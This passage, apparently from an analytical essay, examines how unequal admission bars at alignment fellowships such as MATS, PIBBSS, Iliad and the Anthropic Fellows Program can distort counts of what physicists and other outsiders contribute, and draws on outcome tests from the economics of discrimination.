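| ML engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

The fitted coefficient for ML engineering was slightly negative, which the table shows as zero. Mathematics got more than three times the weight MATS had given it. With the fitted weights, the physicist in the earlier example could close about half of her gap by raising her mathematics score from 2.5 to 4, compared with about a sixth under MATS's formula. If the fitted weights are closer to what mentors want, MATS's formula gave too low a score to outsiders who were strong in mathematics and weak in ML.

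That conclusion needs a lot of caution. If you pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the original formula gives the ranked one a higher score about 67% of the time. The fitted weights raise this to 71%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Giving all five scores equal weight does as well as the original formula.

By the site's broader count, the third stage had 791 empirical applicants, and streams ranked 147 of them. The regression also leaves out 311 of these 791 applicants because they were missing at least one score. Streams ranked about 26% of those left out, against 14% of the 480 who remained, so the missing scores don't look random, and the fitted weights might be different if those scores were available.

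The result on ML engineering has some ordinary explanations. People who are good at it are often also good at software engineering and mathematics, so it is hard to separate the effects of the three skills in a regression. Everyone in the sample had also passed earlier screens, and most had passed one that rewarded ML engineering, which left less variation in that skill to learn from.

*A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* splits the streams by subject and reports a modest positive coefficient for ML engineering in each of the three main groups: interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations, and AI control and oversight. Mathematics matters a great deal for interpretability, where its standardised coefficient is 1.16, against 0.23 for ML engineering, but it has little effect in the other two groups. (The commentary describes its effect in control and oversight as strongly negative,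 but the table gives +0.15.) A mathematically strong physicist therefore has a better chance with interpretability mentors than the general formula would suggest, provided she reaches them.

Individual mentors vary even more. *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of about 0.20 between the composite score and a stream's own ranking. Some streams have correlations above 0.5, and others have slightly negative ones. Two physicists with the same composite score could therefore face very different standards in the third stage.

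The analysis tested the relevance multipliers separately, using values from 0.7 to 1.0 for adjacent experience and from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience. The best combination improved the prediction by no more than about one percentage point, and the commentary concludes that the existing multipliers are "essentially optimal". But if most combinations did about equally well, the data can't show whether 40% or 70% of distant skill carries over. The test also never removed the discount for distant applicants, so it can't show that the discount was needed.

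All these tests check predictions of whom mentors chose, not of who later did good work. No mentor had yet evaluated a summer 2026 fellow when the site went live. If mentors are too wary of unfamiliar CVs, a formula that underrates the same CVs will score well.

### "Helpful but not required"

In its call for applications for the round, MATS (2026) called prior ML experience "helpful but not required" and said that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics and other analytical fields. Its ideal technical applicant had done research at roughly postgraduate level in a field such as physics or neuroscience, and knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed an introductory course.

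The statement is consistent with the formula, which sets no minimum for ML engineering, but it could mislead an outsider about her chances. A distant applicant who scored zero in ML engineering and perfectly in everything else would have a composite score of 2.5. That is almost exactly the average for empirical applicants who reached mentors, and streams ranked fewer than one in five of those applicants. A direct applicant could match her by scoring 2.5 in everything.

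The public statement covers every track, including policy, but the empirical track has further requirements. On that track's page, MATS now seeks fellows "whose primary tool is ML engineering" and says it is essential that they can design and run experiments on deep learning systems. It gives little weight to educational background, so a physicist is welcome if she is already fluent in ML. The page describes later rounds, so the requirement may have been looser in summer 2026.

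Other guidance supports a relevance discount, though not the numbers. Before the summer round, MATS told applicants that mentors look for research ability, "ideally in relevant areas". In its current advice, *How to get into MATS*, it asks for a track record relevant to the chosen stream and recommends improving one's ML engineering. Mentors seem to have cared about relevance before the composite score existed. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls that mentors were most interested in two AI projects and asked little about software engineering or conceptual work.

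Outsiders with little ML experience may do better on the theory track. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, for example, the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, wanted fellows with a strong mathematics background. A count of physicists who went through MATS would combine both tracks, even though one may have selected them for mathematics and the other for ML engineering.

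### Changes before and after summer 2026

MATS was already becoming more selective before the composite score existed. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from MATS, puts the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. It also reports that fellows' technical ability has risen, as measured by mentors' ratings, job placements and a coding test. A tally that pools MATS cohorts therefore has the same problem as one that pools Long-Term Future Fund grantees from different years.

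MATS has since added more direct tests of skill. In summer 2026, each stream could choose to use a test of "research taste", in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 empirical applicants took it, and their results had almost no correlation with their composite scores (0.03). Screening by this test would have favoured quite different people. The analysis doesn't report whether outsiders did better on it.

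By autumn 2026, tests of research taste and technical implementation had become a standard part of the empirical track, according to a listing by Opportunities for Youth (2026). The winter 2027 round also includes a 20-minute reasoning test in the first application, with numerical, probability and spatial problems. MATS says this test needs no specialised preparation. Applicants who advance may have to take a coding assessment lasting three to five hours.

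These changes could help some outsiders and hurt others. A physicist who writes good ML code but has never published any can now show her skill, instead of depending on how a language model evaluates her CV. A physicist who has never trained a model will probably struggle with the coding assessment.

In the winter round, empirical applicants choose their streams only after these assessments, so a poor fit between their research and a stream could no longer affect who passes. Mentors may still mark applicants down for poor fit. MATS has not published the scoring rules for either round.

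## Examine programs built for outsiders, and the hiring that follows

A physicist who applies to MATS competes with ML graduates for the same places. At the PIBBSS fellowship she would compete mostly with philosophers, neuroscientists, biologists and other physicists, because the fellowship exists to bring such people into alignment. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship keeps its old name. Its organisers thought that each of the first three rounds went better than the one before, but they also chose different people and ran the program differently each year, so the improvement doesn't prove that other disciplines have a lot to offer.

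### Three cohorts of fellows

The first PIBBSS fellowship, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. According to PIBBSS, about five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Any claim about what physicists achieved that summer is therefore based on about four people, and their category also includes network theory and biophysics.

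The organisers judged that between 6 and 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also believed that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. They didn't break down either number by field.

The organisers concluded that they should give more weight to applicants' earlier ML exposure for some projects. They also became less likely to accept anyone below graduate level, because fellows with little research experience had found the summer harder. They wanted to be more careful about fellows with competing academic or professional commitments, which could leave less time for the project. The organisers suspected that academic incentives had led some fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have come out sooner. They also thought much of the program's value might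 come from a few big successes, such as drawing in a senior or highly promising scholar, and looked for ways to find such people.

In 2023 the fellowship took 18 people. Its organisers, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, report that fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than in 2022, and that the typical fellow was near the end of a doctorate or a postdoc (Nora and Dusan, 2024). In PIBBSS's review of the 2024 round, which lists 12 fellows, the organisers report that fellows were more senior again, worked more with present-day ML systems and produced more research that was ready to publish.

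| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Research experience | included some junior people | about three years more on average | higher again |
| Time together in person | two retreats, optional stay in Prague | two retreats, six weeks in Prague | opening retreat, three months in London |
| Main additions to the program | – | three project reports per fellow, public symposium | dedicated program director |
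| Organisers' explanation for better research | – | project reports, more focus on output | seniority |

If neuroscientists who joined later did better, the discipline itself can't explain why, because neuroscience changed little between 2022 and 2024. A change in the mix of disciplines might explain some of the improvement. Most of the 2023 projects dealt with natural systems and few with social ones, because PIBBSS had gained more traction in fields like neuroscience, dynamical systems and evolutionary theory. But without results by field, people outside the program can't tell whether the mix mattered.

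Seniority is especially hard to separate from discipline. A physicist with three more years of research has had three more years of physics training, which might be what helps her. She has also stayed in the field while some of her weaker or less determined colleagues probably left. If PIBBSS replaced first-year doctoral students with postdocs, its physicists would be both better trained and more heavily selected.

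The organisers' own explanations have the same problem, because either the fellows' seniority or changes to the programme could explain the results in both years. Nora and Dusan credit the 2023 improvement to the organisers' greater focus on output and to the project reports, in which fellows set out their goals, plans and progress at the start, middle and end. But fellows' research experience also rose by three years in 2023. In 2024 the organisers credited seniority, but they had also moved the fellowship to London, doubled the time fellows spent together and hired someone to run it.

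The changes in format may also have altered who applied. Fellows in 2022 could do nearly all the work from home, but by 2024 the program was a three-month residency, which is harder for someone with small children or a lab to run. This would select some people over others, although nobody at PIBBSS describes it as a way of doing so.

The cohorts also can't be compared on a common scale. For 2022, the organisers counted the fellows who made interesting progress, while for 2023 they mainly reported being "considerably more excited" about the research. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, and one mentor called some of the interpretability work "a 70th percentile paper". All these judgments come from people who had chosen the fellows or worked with them. The organisers were also trying to attract applicants and funding, and they reserved the full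 2024 review for funders. In a later online discussion, however, Ammann said that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy" with PIBBSS's concrete research outputs.

The sample is too small for the simplest remedy, which would be to compare fellows of equal seniority and ML experience within the same year. With 50 fellows spread over three years and seven groups of fields, each group has on average between two and three people per year, and dividing them by seniority leaves almost nobody to compare.

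Individual projects are better evidence of what a discipline contributes. In 2023 Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, ran experiments on what groups of language models might be able to do that a single model can't. That question came fairly directly from his earlier work. In 2024 Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into separate features. He found that some features tend to occur together, though researchers might have expected them to be independent. The organisers praise the rigour he brought from science, but an able statistician might have found the same thing. A tally would count both projects as contributions from biology, even though its role in the second is less clear.

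A fellow from the 2023 round had a more mixed view of neuroscience, having learned that its methods "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use in interpretability. The fellow still thought that one approach, studying the geometry of activity across many neurons, was a good candidate. This is only one person's opinion, but it at least concerns the discipline's methods rather than the quality of the people who were admitted.

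### What PIBBSS has said about its selection

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He thought it had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, and cited Adam Shai's work on interpretability, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's on tort law. But he wasn't sure that PIBBSS was choosing people in the best way, because MATS had found selection hard, and he urged PIBBSS to publish its process and ask for comments. He said he had not examined that process himself.

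Clem von Stengel, who had led that year's fellowship, agreed in the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS* that publishing it was important and that PIBBSS did not do this very well. Von Stengel also wanted people outside AI safety to be able to comment, which seems sensible for a program that has to judge work in a dozen fields.

Nešić said that board members, alumni, mentors and other people who knew PIBBSS well read CVs and letters of motivation. Applicants who got through wrote research proposals as a trial, then had interviews and were matched with mentors. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, added that mentors made the final decisions on the fellowship. An outsider's chances would therefore depend partly on whether one of that year's mentors could see a use for her field.

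Nešić also gave the clearest evidence that selection had tightened. He said PIBBSS "raised our bar" as it became more popular, so the number of people passing the first stage stayed the same over two years. He didn't say how much applications had grown. Suppose they doubled from 300 to 600 and PIBBSS passed 60 people each time. If scores followed a normal distribution, the average score of those who passed would rise by about a third of a standard deviation, even if the applicants were no better than before. Fellows from every discipline would look more impressive without any change in the disciplines themselves.

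PIBBSS was becoming more interested in ML over the same period. Ammann had concluded that theory needs regular contact with experiments, and she wanted roughly 10–15% of each cohort to be people or projects in empirical ML. Above 20%, she would worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential. Some of those people might not be outsiders, so counting every PIBBSS alumnus as a success for other disciplines could slightly overstate the total.

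Teixeira favoured research that gets quick feedback from current deep learning systems. One commenter asked whether PIBBSS would admit scientists like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work the commenter thought had depended little on such feedback. Teixeira said yes, and thought that Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the practical technology of their day. Even so, applicants will find it easier to satisfy him if their ideas can be tested on a language model this summer. He said the fellowship was designed to take more risks than the affiliate program, which offers longer positions to established researchers and follows his own research tastes more closely in selecting them.

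Shai's success illustrates how much of a program's results can come from choosing people well. Ammann cited PIBBSS's support for him and his colleagues as a great example of helping a new research agenda develop, but noted that their ideas were "already relatively mature" compared with others it might support. PIBBSS may still have helped them a lot, but a researcher who arrives with a workable agenda is more likely to succeed than one with only a doctorate in the same subject.

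### Later rounds and the Iliad programs

PIBBSS has continued to look for experienced researchers. Its call for applications for the 2025 round sought doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but people with comparable research experience could apply without those credentials. PIBBSS also added a track on cooperation between AI systems that year.

The 2026 program had a summer cohort in London and a winter cohort of about 20 in Cape Town. For the winter cohort, PIBBSS (2026) asked for a CV and a 600–800 word personal statement, followed by three rounds of interviews. Its list of relevant fields runs from mathematics and physics to linguistics, media studies and the humanities. The call includes no scoring rule. It's hard to say whether the admission standard kept rising, because a second cohort in the same year adds both places and chances to apply.

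PIBBSS also worked with Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, on a six-week residency in early 2026. It was for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, or people with equivalent experience. According to a repost of the call from PIBBSS, each resident would produce a research proposal, and Iliad would help submit it to funders such as Open Philanthropy and UK AISI. If the residents later win more grants than others, this help may be part of the reason.

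Iliad has since replaced the residency with two programs. The Intensive is a taught introduction to alignment lasting about a month, and the Fellowship offers three months of research with a mentor. People who do very well in the Intensive may go on to the Fellowship, which is more selective. Iliad does not require a doctorate for the Fellowship, but an organiser said they were looking for the sort of people who would have one or be working on one.

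Iliad chose applicants for its later 2026 programs "on the basis of estimated mathematical strength" (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026). This makes it very difficult to separate discipline from ability. If Iliad's alumni do well, someone tallying results by discipline would credit mathematics, although Iliad chose them for being unusually good at it. An average mathematics graduate might do much worse. Mathematics counted for only 7% of the MATS formula, so the same person might easily get into Iliad and be rejected by MATS's empirical track.

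Iliad reports that its April 2026 Intensive accepted 16 of 40 applicants. That 40% rate was about seven times the rate at which MATS made offers that summer, but Iliad's bar wasn't necessarily lower. A course in the mathematics of alignment probably puts off most people who aren't confident in their mathematics, whereas MATS attracts applicants with a wide range of skills.

The bar may also have moved within the year. An organiser at Iliad told someone studying undergraduate mathematics independently that they would probably have got into the April cohort, but said he couldn't predict the bar for later ones. Iliad (2026) then added three more Fellowship cohorts, citing the number and quality of its applicants. The extra places could have lowered the bar, or kept it steady as more people applied.

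### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship is open to outsiders, though Anthropic didn't design it for them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, each spending four months on an empirical project with mentors from the company. Anthropic tells applicants that it cares much more about ability to do research than credentials, and that they don't need published papers, a doctorate or ML experience.

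For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, however, Anthropic required fluency in Python, the programming language most ML researchers use. Strong candidates might also have contributed to open-source software or have experience with empirical ML research, language models, deep learning software or one of the program's research areas. A physicist could meet every requirement without having any of these advantages.

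*Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a careers page from the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering, describes strong Python as the main technical requirement for the cohort starting in January 2027. This requirement affects some disciplines much more than others. An astrophysicist who analyses telescope data probably uses Python every day, while a philosopher of science or a legal theorist may never have written a program, and some pure mathematicians haven't either. In most of the fields that Anthropic names, including computer science and cybersecurity, people learn to code.

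Candidates for the 2026 cohorts of Anthropic fellows went through an initial application, a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. They also needed the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, since Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for fellows. PIBBSS accepts applicants from all countries, so an excellent physicist in Buenos Aires might be counted among PIBBSS fellows but not among Anthropic fellows.

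Many fellows later take a job at Anthropic. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. The more recent figure, over 35%, counts fellows who joined. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic became more selective, because the two figures cover different cohorts and some fellows may have turned down offers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the share who receive offers at 25% to 50%. None of these figures separates physicists from ML graduates.

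Some of this success comes from choosing people who want the job. Anthropic looks for applicants who are excited to move into full-time empirical safety research and interested in working there. A physicist who plans to return to her university afterwards fits that description less well, and admitting her would lower the hiring rate.

For permanent jobs, Anthropic asks for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. It describes AI research as an empirical science, like physics and biology, and says it greatly values communication skills. These statements shouldn't deter a physicist from applying, but a former fellow has an advantage over her because Anthropic has already seen four months of the fellow's work. Anthropic says strong performance in the program may show that someone would be a good fit.

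OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI each make their own hiring decisions, and a single organisation may look for different things in an interpretability researcher and an engineer. A count of outsiders "hired by AI labs" therefore combines people who met different hiring criteria.

### One screen after another

When a fellowship and an employer both prefer the same trait, the people who get through both will have much more of it than the applicants did, even if each preference is moderate. Suppose that 1,000 physicists apply to a fellowship and 200 of them are ML-fluent. The fellowship admits 20% of the fluent applicants and 5% of the rest. An employer then hires 50% of the fluent fellows and 20% of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

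| | ML-fluent | Not ML-fluent | Share who are ML-fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to the fellowship | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Became fellows | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Got a job | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Among physicists who apply, the odds of being ML-fluent are 1 to 4. Fluent applicants are four times as likely as others to become fellows, so the odds among fellows are even. The employer's hiring multiplies the odds by 2.5, to 5 to 2, or a fluent share of 71%. If a second employer with the same preferences later hired from this group, the share would reach 86%. Someone who counted the 28 physicists with jobs might recommend recruiting more physicists, although most of the 28 were ML-fluent, unlike the typical physicist who applied.

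The effect could be weaker in practice. A fellow who arrived without ML skills has had several months to learn some, and she may have had to be exceptional in other ways to get in. The employer might then have little reason to prefer her ML-fluent colleagues.

General ability accumulates in a similar way. Suppose a fellowship admits the top 10% of applicants by a score that reflects ability and chance equally (each contributes half of the variance), and both are normally distributed. The fellows' average ability would be about 1.24 standard deviations above that of all applicants. If an employer then gave the fellows a new test of the same quality and hired the top 35%, the average would rise by about 0.49, to about 1.73. Hiring the top 35% of the original applicants with the same test would have produced a gain of 0.75, but the fellows differ less in ability, so selecting among them raises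 the average less.

The employer gains less if it relies on the same evidence as the fellowship. If it hired the fellows with the highest scores on the original test, their average ability would be about 1.56, because it would again be rewarding some people who had scored well by luck. The same luck can count twice when both organisations read the same paper or ask the same referee. Anthropic has much better evidence about its own fellows, having watched them work for four months, and should be able to correct some of its earlier mistakes. But it can't correct its mistakes about people it rejected, such as a capable physicist, because they never do the four months of work that would have shown their ability.

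Successive screens don't always favour the same traits. PIBBSS may admit someone because her methods are unfamiliar in alignment, while an AI company may prefer people who can run experiments immediately. The PIBBSS alumni the company hires would then tend to be those who most resembled its existing staff. Alumni who relied more on their home discipline might work elsewhere, and a count of hires would leave them out. Weil, whose work Kidd admired, was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 fellowship. The paper he wrote there, which required legal training but not fluency in Python, was about using liability law to make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create, including risks too large to insure.

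## Calculate how far an unequal bar can inflate a count

A higher bar for outsiders makes them look better in a count, and a simple model shows how large this bias can be. The model assumes that discipline makes no difference to alignment work, so any lead the outsiders have comes entirely from selection.

Suppose that 20,000 insiders (people whose main training was in ML or AI safety) and 20,000 outsiders apply, and that ability at alignment work follows the same normal curve in both groups. Ability is given in standard deviations above the average applicant, so about one applicant in six is above 1. The screen measures ability perfectly and admits insiders above 1.5 and outsiders above 2.0.

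These bars are invented but plausible. MATS made about one offer for every eighteen applicants in summer 2026, which would have meant a bar of about 1.6 if it had ranked everyone on a single normally distributed score. The relevance multiplier is a reason to expect a higher bar for outsiders from distant fields, though nobody has published how much higher.

The average ability of the people above a bar *c* is:

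- mean above the bar = φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*))

Here φ(*c*) is the height of the normal curve at the bar, which is e^(−*c*²/2)/√(2π). Φ(*c*) is the share of applicants below the bar, so 1 − Φ(*c*) is the share who get in. The formula gives the average ability of those who get in by dividing their total ability per applicant by that share. The total is φ(*c*) because the slope of the normal curve at any point *x* is −*x* times its height.

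For insiders, φ(1.5) is 0.1295 and 1 − Φ(1.5) is 0.0668, which gives a mean of 1.94. For outsiders, φ(2.0) is 0.05399 and 1 − Φ(2.0) is 0.02275, which gives a mean of 2.37. The outsiders who enter therefore average 0.43 higher than the insiders who enter. This gap is slightly smaller than the 0.5 between the bars because the curve falls proportionally faster further out, so people above a higher bar cluster closer to it.

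### Rate per entrant and rate per applicant

People who count achievements usually count only the best work, where the difference between the groups is more striking than the gap of 0.43. Suppose that only people with ability above 3 ever produce a notable contribution. About 27 of the 20,000 applicants in each group are that able, and all of them get in.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
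| Applied | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Entered | 1,336 | 455 |
| Produced a notable contribution | 27 | 27 |
| Rate per entrant | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Rate per applicant | 0.135% | 0.135% |

Someone who looked only at the entrants could truthfully report that outsiders make up a quarter of the field and produce half of its notable work. Outsiders succeed nearly three times as often as insiders per entrant, but equally often per applicant. The whole difference comes from 881 insiders with ability between 1.5 and 2.0, who get in but do nothing notable, which lowers the insiders' success rate per entrant.

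The choice of 3 as the standard for notable work doesn't affect the size of this distortion, as long as the screen admits everyone who would go on to do notable work. The group with the lower admission rate then has the higher success rate, by the ratio of the two admission rates. In the model, 6.7% of insiders and 2.3% of outsiders get in, so the outsiders who get in succeed 2.9 times as often. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. If a fellowship admitted 6% of ML graduates and 4% of physicists from equally able pools, the physicists who got in would succeed 1.5 times as often.

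The shortcut fails if notable work takes less ability than the outsiders' bar. If it took an ability of only 1.75, every outsider who entered would produce notable work, compared with 60% of insiders who entered. But the screen would also have rejected many outsiders who could have produced it, so only 2.3% of outsider applicants would succeed, compared with 4.0% of insider applicants.

### Changing one assumption at a time

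The next table shows three changes to the model. Performance equals ability in every row except the last, where outsiders' training makes them worse at alignment.

| | Average performance of entrants (insiders / outsiders) | Rate per entrant (insiders / outsiders) | Notable contributors per 20,000 applicants (insiders / outsiders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.94 / 2.37 | 2.0% / 5.9% | 27 / 27 |
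| Screen correlates only 0.5 with ability | 0.97 / 1.19 | 1.1% / 2.0% | 15 / 9 |
| Outsiders' bar at 1.0 | 1.94 / 1.53 | 2.0% / 0.9% | 27 / 27 |
| Outsiders' training lowers performance by 0.2 | 1.94 / 2.17 | 2.0% / 3.0% | 27 / 14 |

No real screen measures ability perfectly. If a screen's scores have a correlation of *q* with ability, the average ability above each bar is *q* times what the formula gives, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gap, to 0.22. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for a fellowship. In three MATS cohorts, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

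A noisy screen makes the success rate per entrant less distorted, but it also distorts the rate per applicant, which was correct in the original model. The screen now mistakenly rejects many of the 27 ablest people in each group, and it rejects more of them among outsiders, whose bar is higher. Although the groups are equally able, outsiders succeed about 1.8 times as often per entrant, and insiders succeed about 1.7 times as often per applicant.

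The bar for outsiders could also be lower than the one for insiders, for example because a funder wants variety. In a call for applications due by 6 September 2026, MATS says it looks for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook". This doesn't show that MATS accepts weaker applicants, but some program might. With an outsider bar of 1.0, about 3,170 outsiders would enter, and their success rate would drop to less than half the insiders' rate. The same 27 outsiders would still do the same work, but a funder who saw only the rate might stop recruiting from their disciplines.

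In the last row, a physicist performs 0.2 worse at alignment than an equally able ML graduate. This handicap halves the outsiders' notable contributions, but they still succeed 1.5 times as often per entrant because the higher bar more than offsets it. The higher bar can hide a handicap of up to 0.43 from someone comparing average performance, and up to about 0.31 from someone comparing success rates. With a handicap of 0.4, outsiders would have a better average but a lower success rate, so two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same entrants.

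### One number and two unknowns

All of these cases fit one equation for the difference in average performance between the outsiders and insiders who got in:

- observed difference = discipline effect + difference in selected ability

In the model, the second term is the gap between the two means above the bars, multiplied by *q* if the screen is noisy. An observer with only the entrants' results knows the left-hand side but neither of the terms on the right. The table gives four possible pairs of values for those terms, each pair adding up to 0.43, assuming a perfect screen and an insider bar of 1.5.

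| Discipline effect | Outsiders' bar | Difference in selected ability | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.84 | 1.0 | −0.41 | 0.43 |
| +0.43 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 2.0 | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| −0.20 | 2.22 | +0.63 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the discipline is extremely useful to alignment, and in the last it does some harm. Ruling out any of the rows takes separate evidence about one of the two terms, such as what scores the screen required of each group and how closely those scores track ability. Following more entrants for longer would measure the 0.43 more precisely but would not rule out any row.

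People who read a count by discipline as a measure of what each discipline contributes are assuming that the second row applies, usually without noticing. The equation also allows applicants to differ by field. If fields send people from different parts of their ability range, as in the Roy model, the people selected can differ in ability even when the bar is the same.

### How economists use the same equation

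Economists who study discrimination start with the same observed difference but make the opposite assumption, that the groups would do equally well at the same level of measured quality. They then treat better results in one group as evidence that it faced a higher bar. This is called an *outcome test*, and Gary Becker first proposed it in 1957.

Becker (1993) used mortgages to explain the idea in *Nobel Lecture*. Studies of bank lending had mostly compared how often banks approved black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker thought this was the wrong procedure, and that researchers should ask whether banks' loans to black borrowers were more profitable. A bank that discriminates will accept some barely profitable white applicants whom it would have rejected if they were black, so its loans to black borrowers should earn more.

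Academic publishing is a closer parallel to alignment. In *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2020) compared papers by women and men that had similar referee evaluations and other observable characteristics. The women's papers received about 25% more citations. If referees had applied the same standard to everyone, and citations were a fair measure of quality, papers with equal evaluations should have received about as many citations as each other.

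The data in the 2019 draft by Card and colleagues cover nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading journals and include citation counts for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Nobody seems to have comparable records of what became of the physicists whom alignment funders rejected.

Their result depended heavily on what they adjusted for. When they adjusted only for the evaluations, the journal and the year, women's papers had about 7% fewer citations than men's. Women's advantage appeared after they also adjusted for the authors' earlier publications, the number of authors and the field. Earlier publications mattered most, because they strongly predict citations and women had fewer of them on average. A comparison of physicists with ML graduates could also change sign depending on whether it adjusts for seniority.

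Card and colleagues offered two main explanations for the 25%. Referees might demand more of women, or women's papers might have features that attract citations but that referees don't reward, such as more empirical work and less formal modelling. The researchers tested the second explanation on 1,719 published papers. Adjusting for how theoretical or empirical a paper was reduced the women's citation advantage from 12 to 9 log points (close to percentages), but the standard error was 13, too large to show whether the second explanation was right.

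Those explanations correspond to the two terms in the equation. If physicists did better work than ML graduates with the same review score, reviewers might have marked physicists too harshly. Or physics might add something that the scores miss, which would be a discipline effect. Researchers can't use an outcome test to distinguish the two explanations unless they rule one out on other grounds.

The measure of success may be unfair to one group. In a survey accompanying the study, economists expected women to receive about 6% fewer citations than men for work of the same quality. If they were right, citations understate how unequal the referees' standards were. In alignment, if ML researchers decide which contributions are notable and overlook papers in unfamiliar notation, the count will understate what physicists achieved.

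### Why averages mislead

Even if there is no discipline effect, better average results don't prove that a group faced a higher bar. An average includes people far above the bar, and their number depends on the shape of the group's distribution. This problem is called *infra-marginality*.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate it with police searches of cars. Suppose that some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while for black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers can tell the types apart, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers. The officers use the same bar for everyone, but an outcome test would indicate bias against black drivers, because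 a low success rate usually suggests that officers search a group on weak suspicion.

The same thing could happen in alignment without unequal treatment. Suppose a fellowship holds everyone to a bar of 1.5, but ability varies more among outsiders, with a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1, perhaps because those who apply include both established professors and curious undergraduates. The outsiders who get in would average 2.11, against 1.94 for insiders, and 7.1% of them would produce notable work, against 2.0%. This moderately wider spread inflates the success rate by a factor of 3.5, more than the unequal bars did.

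Simoiu and colleagues also show that knowing how often a screen selects from each group may not help. In their imaginary example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates fit a bar of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, which would be discrimination against red drivers, but they fit bars of 30% and 25% equally well, which would be discrimination against blue drivers. Both pairs fit because each group has three unknowns (its bar, and the average and spread of its distribution), and the observer has only two rates per group.

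*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, describes the same difficulty in hiring. An auditor can observe how hired candidates perform but usually can't observe how qualified the whole pool was. Someone counting alignment contributors is in the same position.

This problem may have affected an analysis of police searches in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband on 16% and 13% of those they searched. An outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead estimated the bars and the distributions together and put the bar at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. They thought their estimate was probably more accurate but said it was hard to be sure. Their method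 used data on 4.5 million stops by 100 police departments. Alignment has only a handful of large programs and a couple of thousand applicants per round, which is far too little data for this method.

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved that a group with both a lower admission rate and better results than another must have faced a higher bar, provided that the ratio of its numbers to the other group's only rises, or only falls, as quality increases. Two normal distributions of quality with the same spread meet this condition. If funders published admission rates by discipline, anyone could apply the test to physicists.

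In the example with the wider spread, the test would correctly find no evidence of a higher bar, because 11.5% of outsiders get in, compared with 6.7% of insiders. But if the average outsider applicant were also 0.6 weaker, only 4.6% of outsiders would get in, and those admitted would still average 2.02. The admission rate and the results would then both wrongly suggest a higher bar. The proviso fails here because outsiders outnumber insiders among the weakest applicants and among the very strongest, but not in between.

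Gaebler and Goel checked the proviso on data about loan defaults, law students' bar exam results, reoffending and police searches, and found that it approximately held in all four. It is most likely to hold where both groups are about equally easy to judge. That is doubtful in alignment, where a reviewer who knows ML may be able to tell a good ML graduate from a mediocre one but may give most physicists similar, middling scores. Outsiders' scores would then be less spread out than insiders', and their average results would tend to look worse under an equal bar.

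### Comparing marginal entrants

The usual remedy is to compare only the entrants who just got in, like Becker's barely profitable white applicants. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) states the principle that if a decision-maker is unbiased, marginal people from each group should be equally valuable on average. Applying this requires records that show who is marginal, which a tally doesn't include.

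With a perfect screen and a single bar of 1.5, marginal entrants from both groups have an ability of 1.5, however much outsiders vary. Comparing them therefore removes the misleading lead of 0.17 in the averages. If the bar for outsiders is 2.0 instead, the marginal outsider is ahead by 0.5, the difference between the bars.

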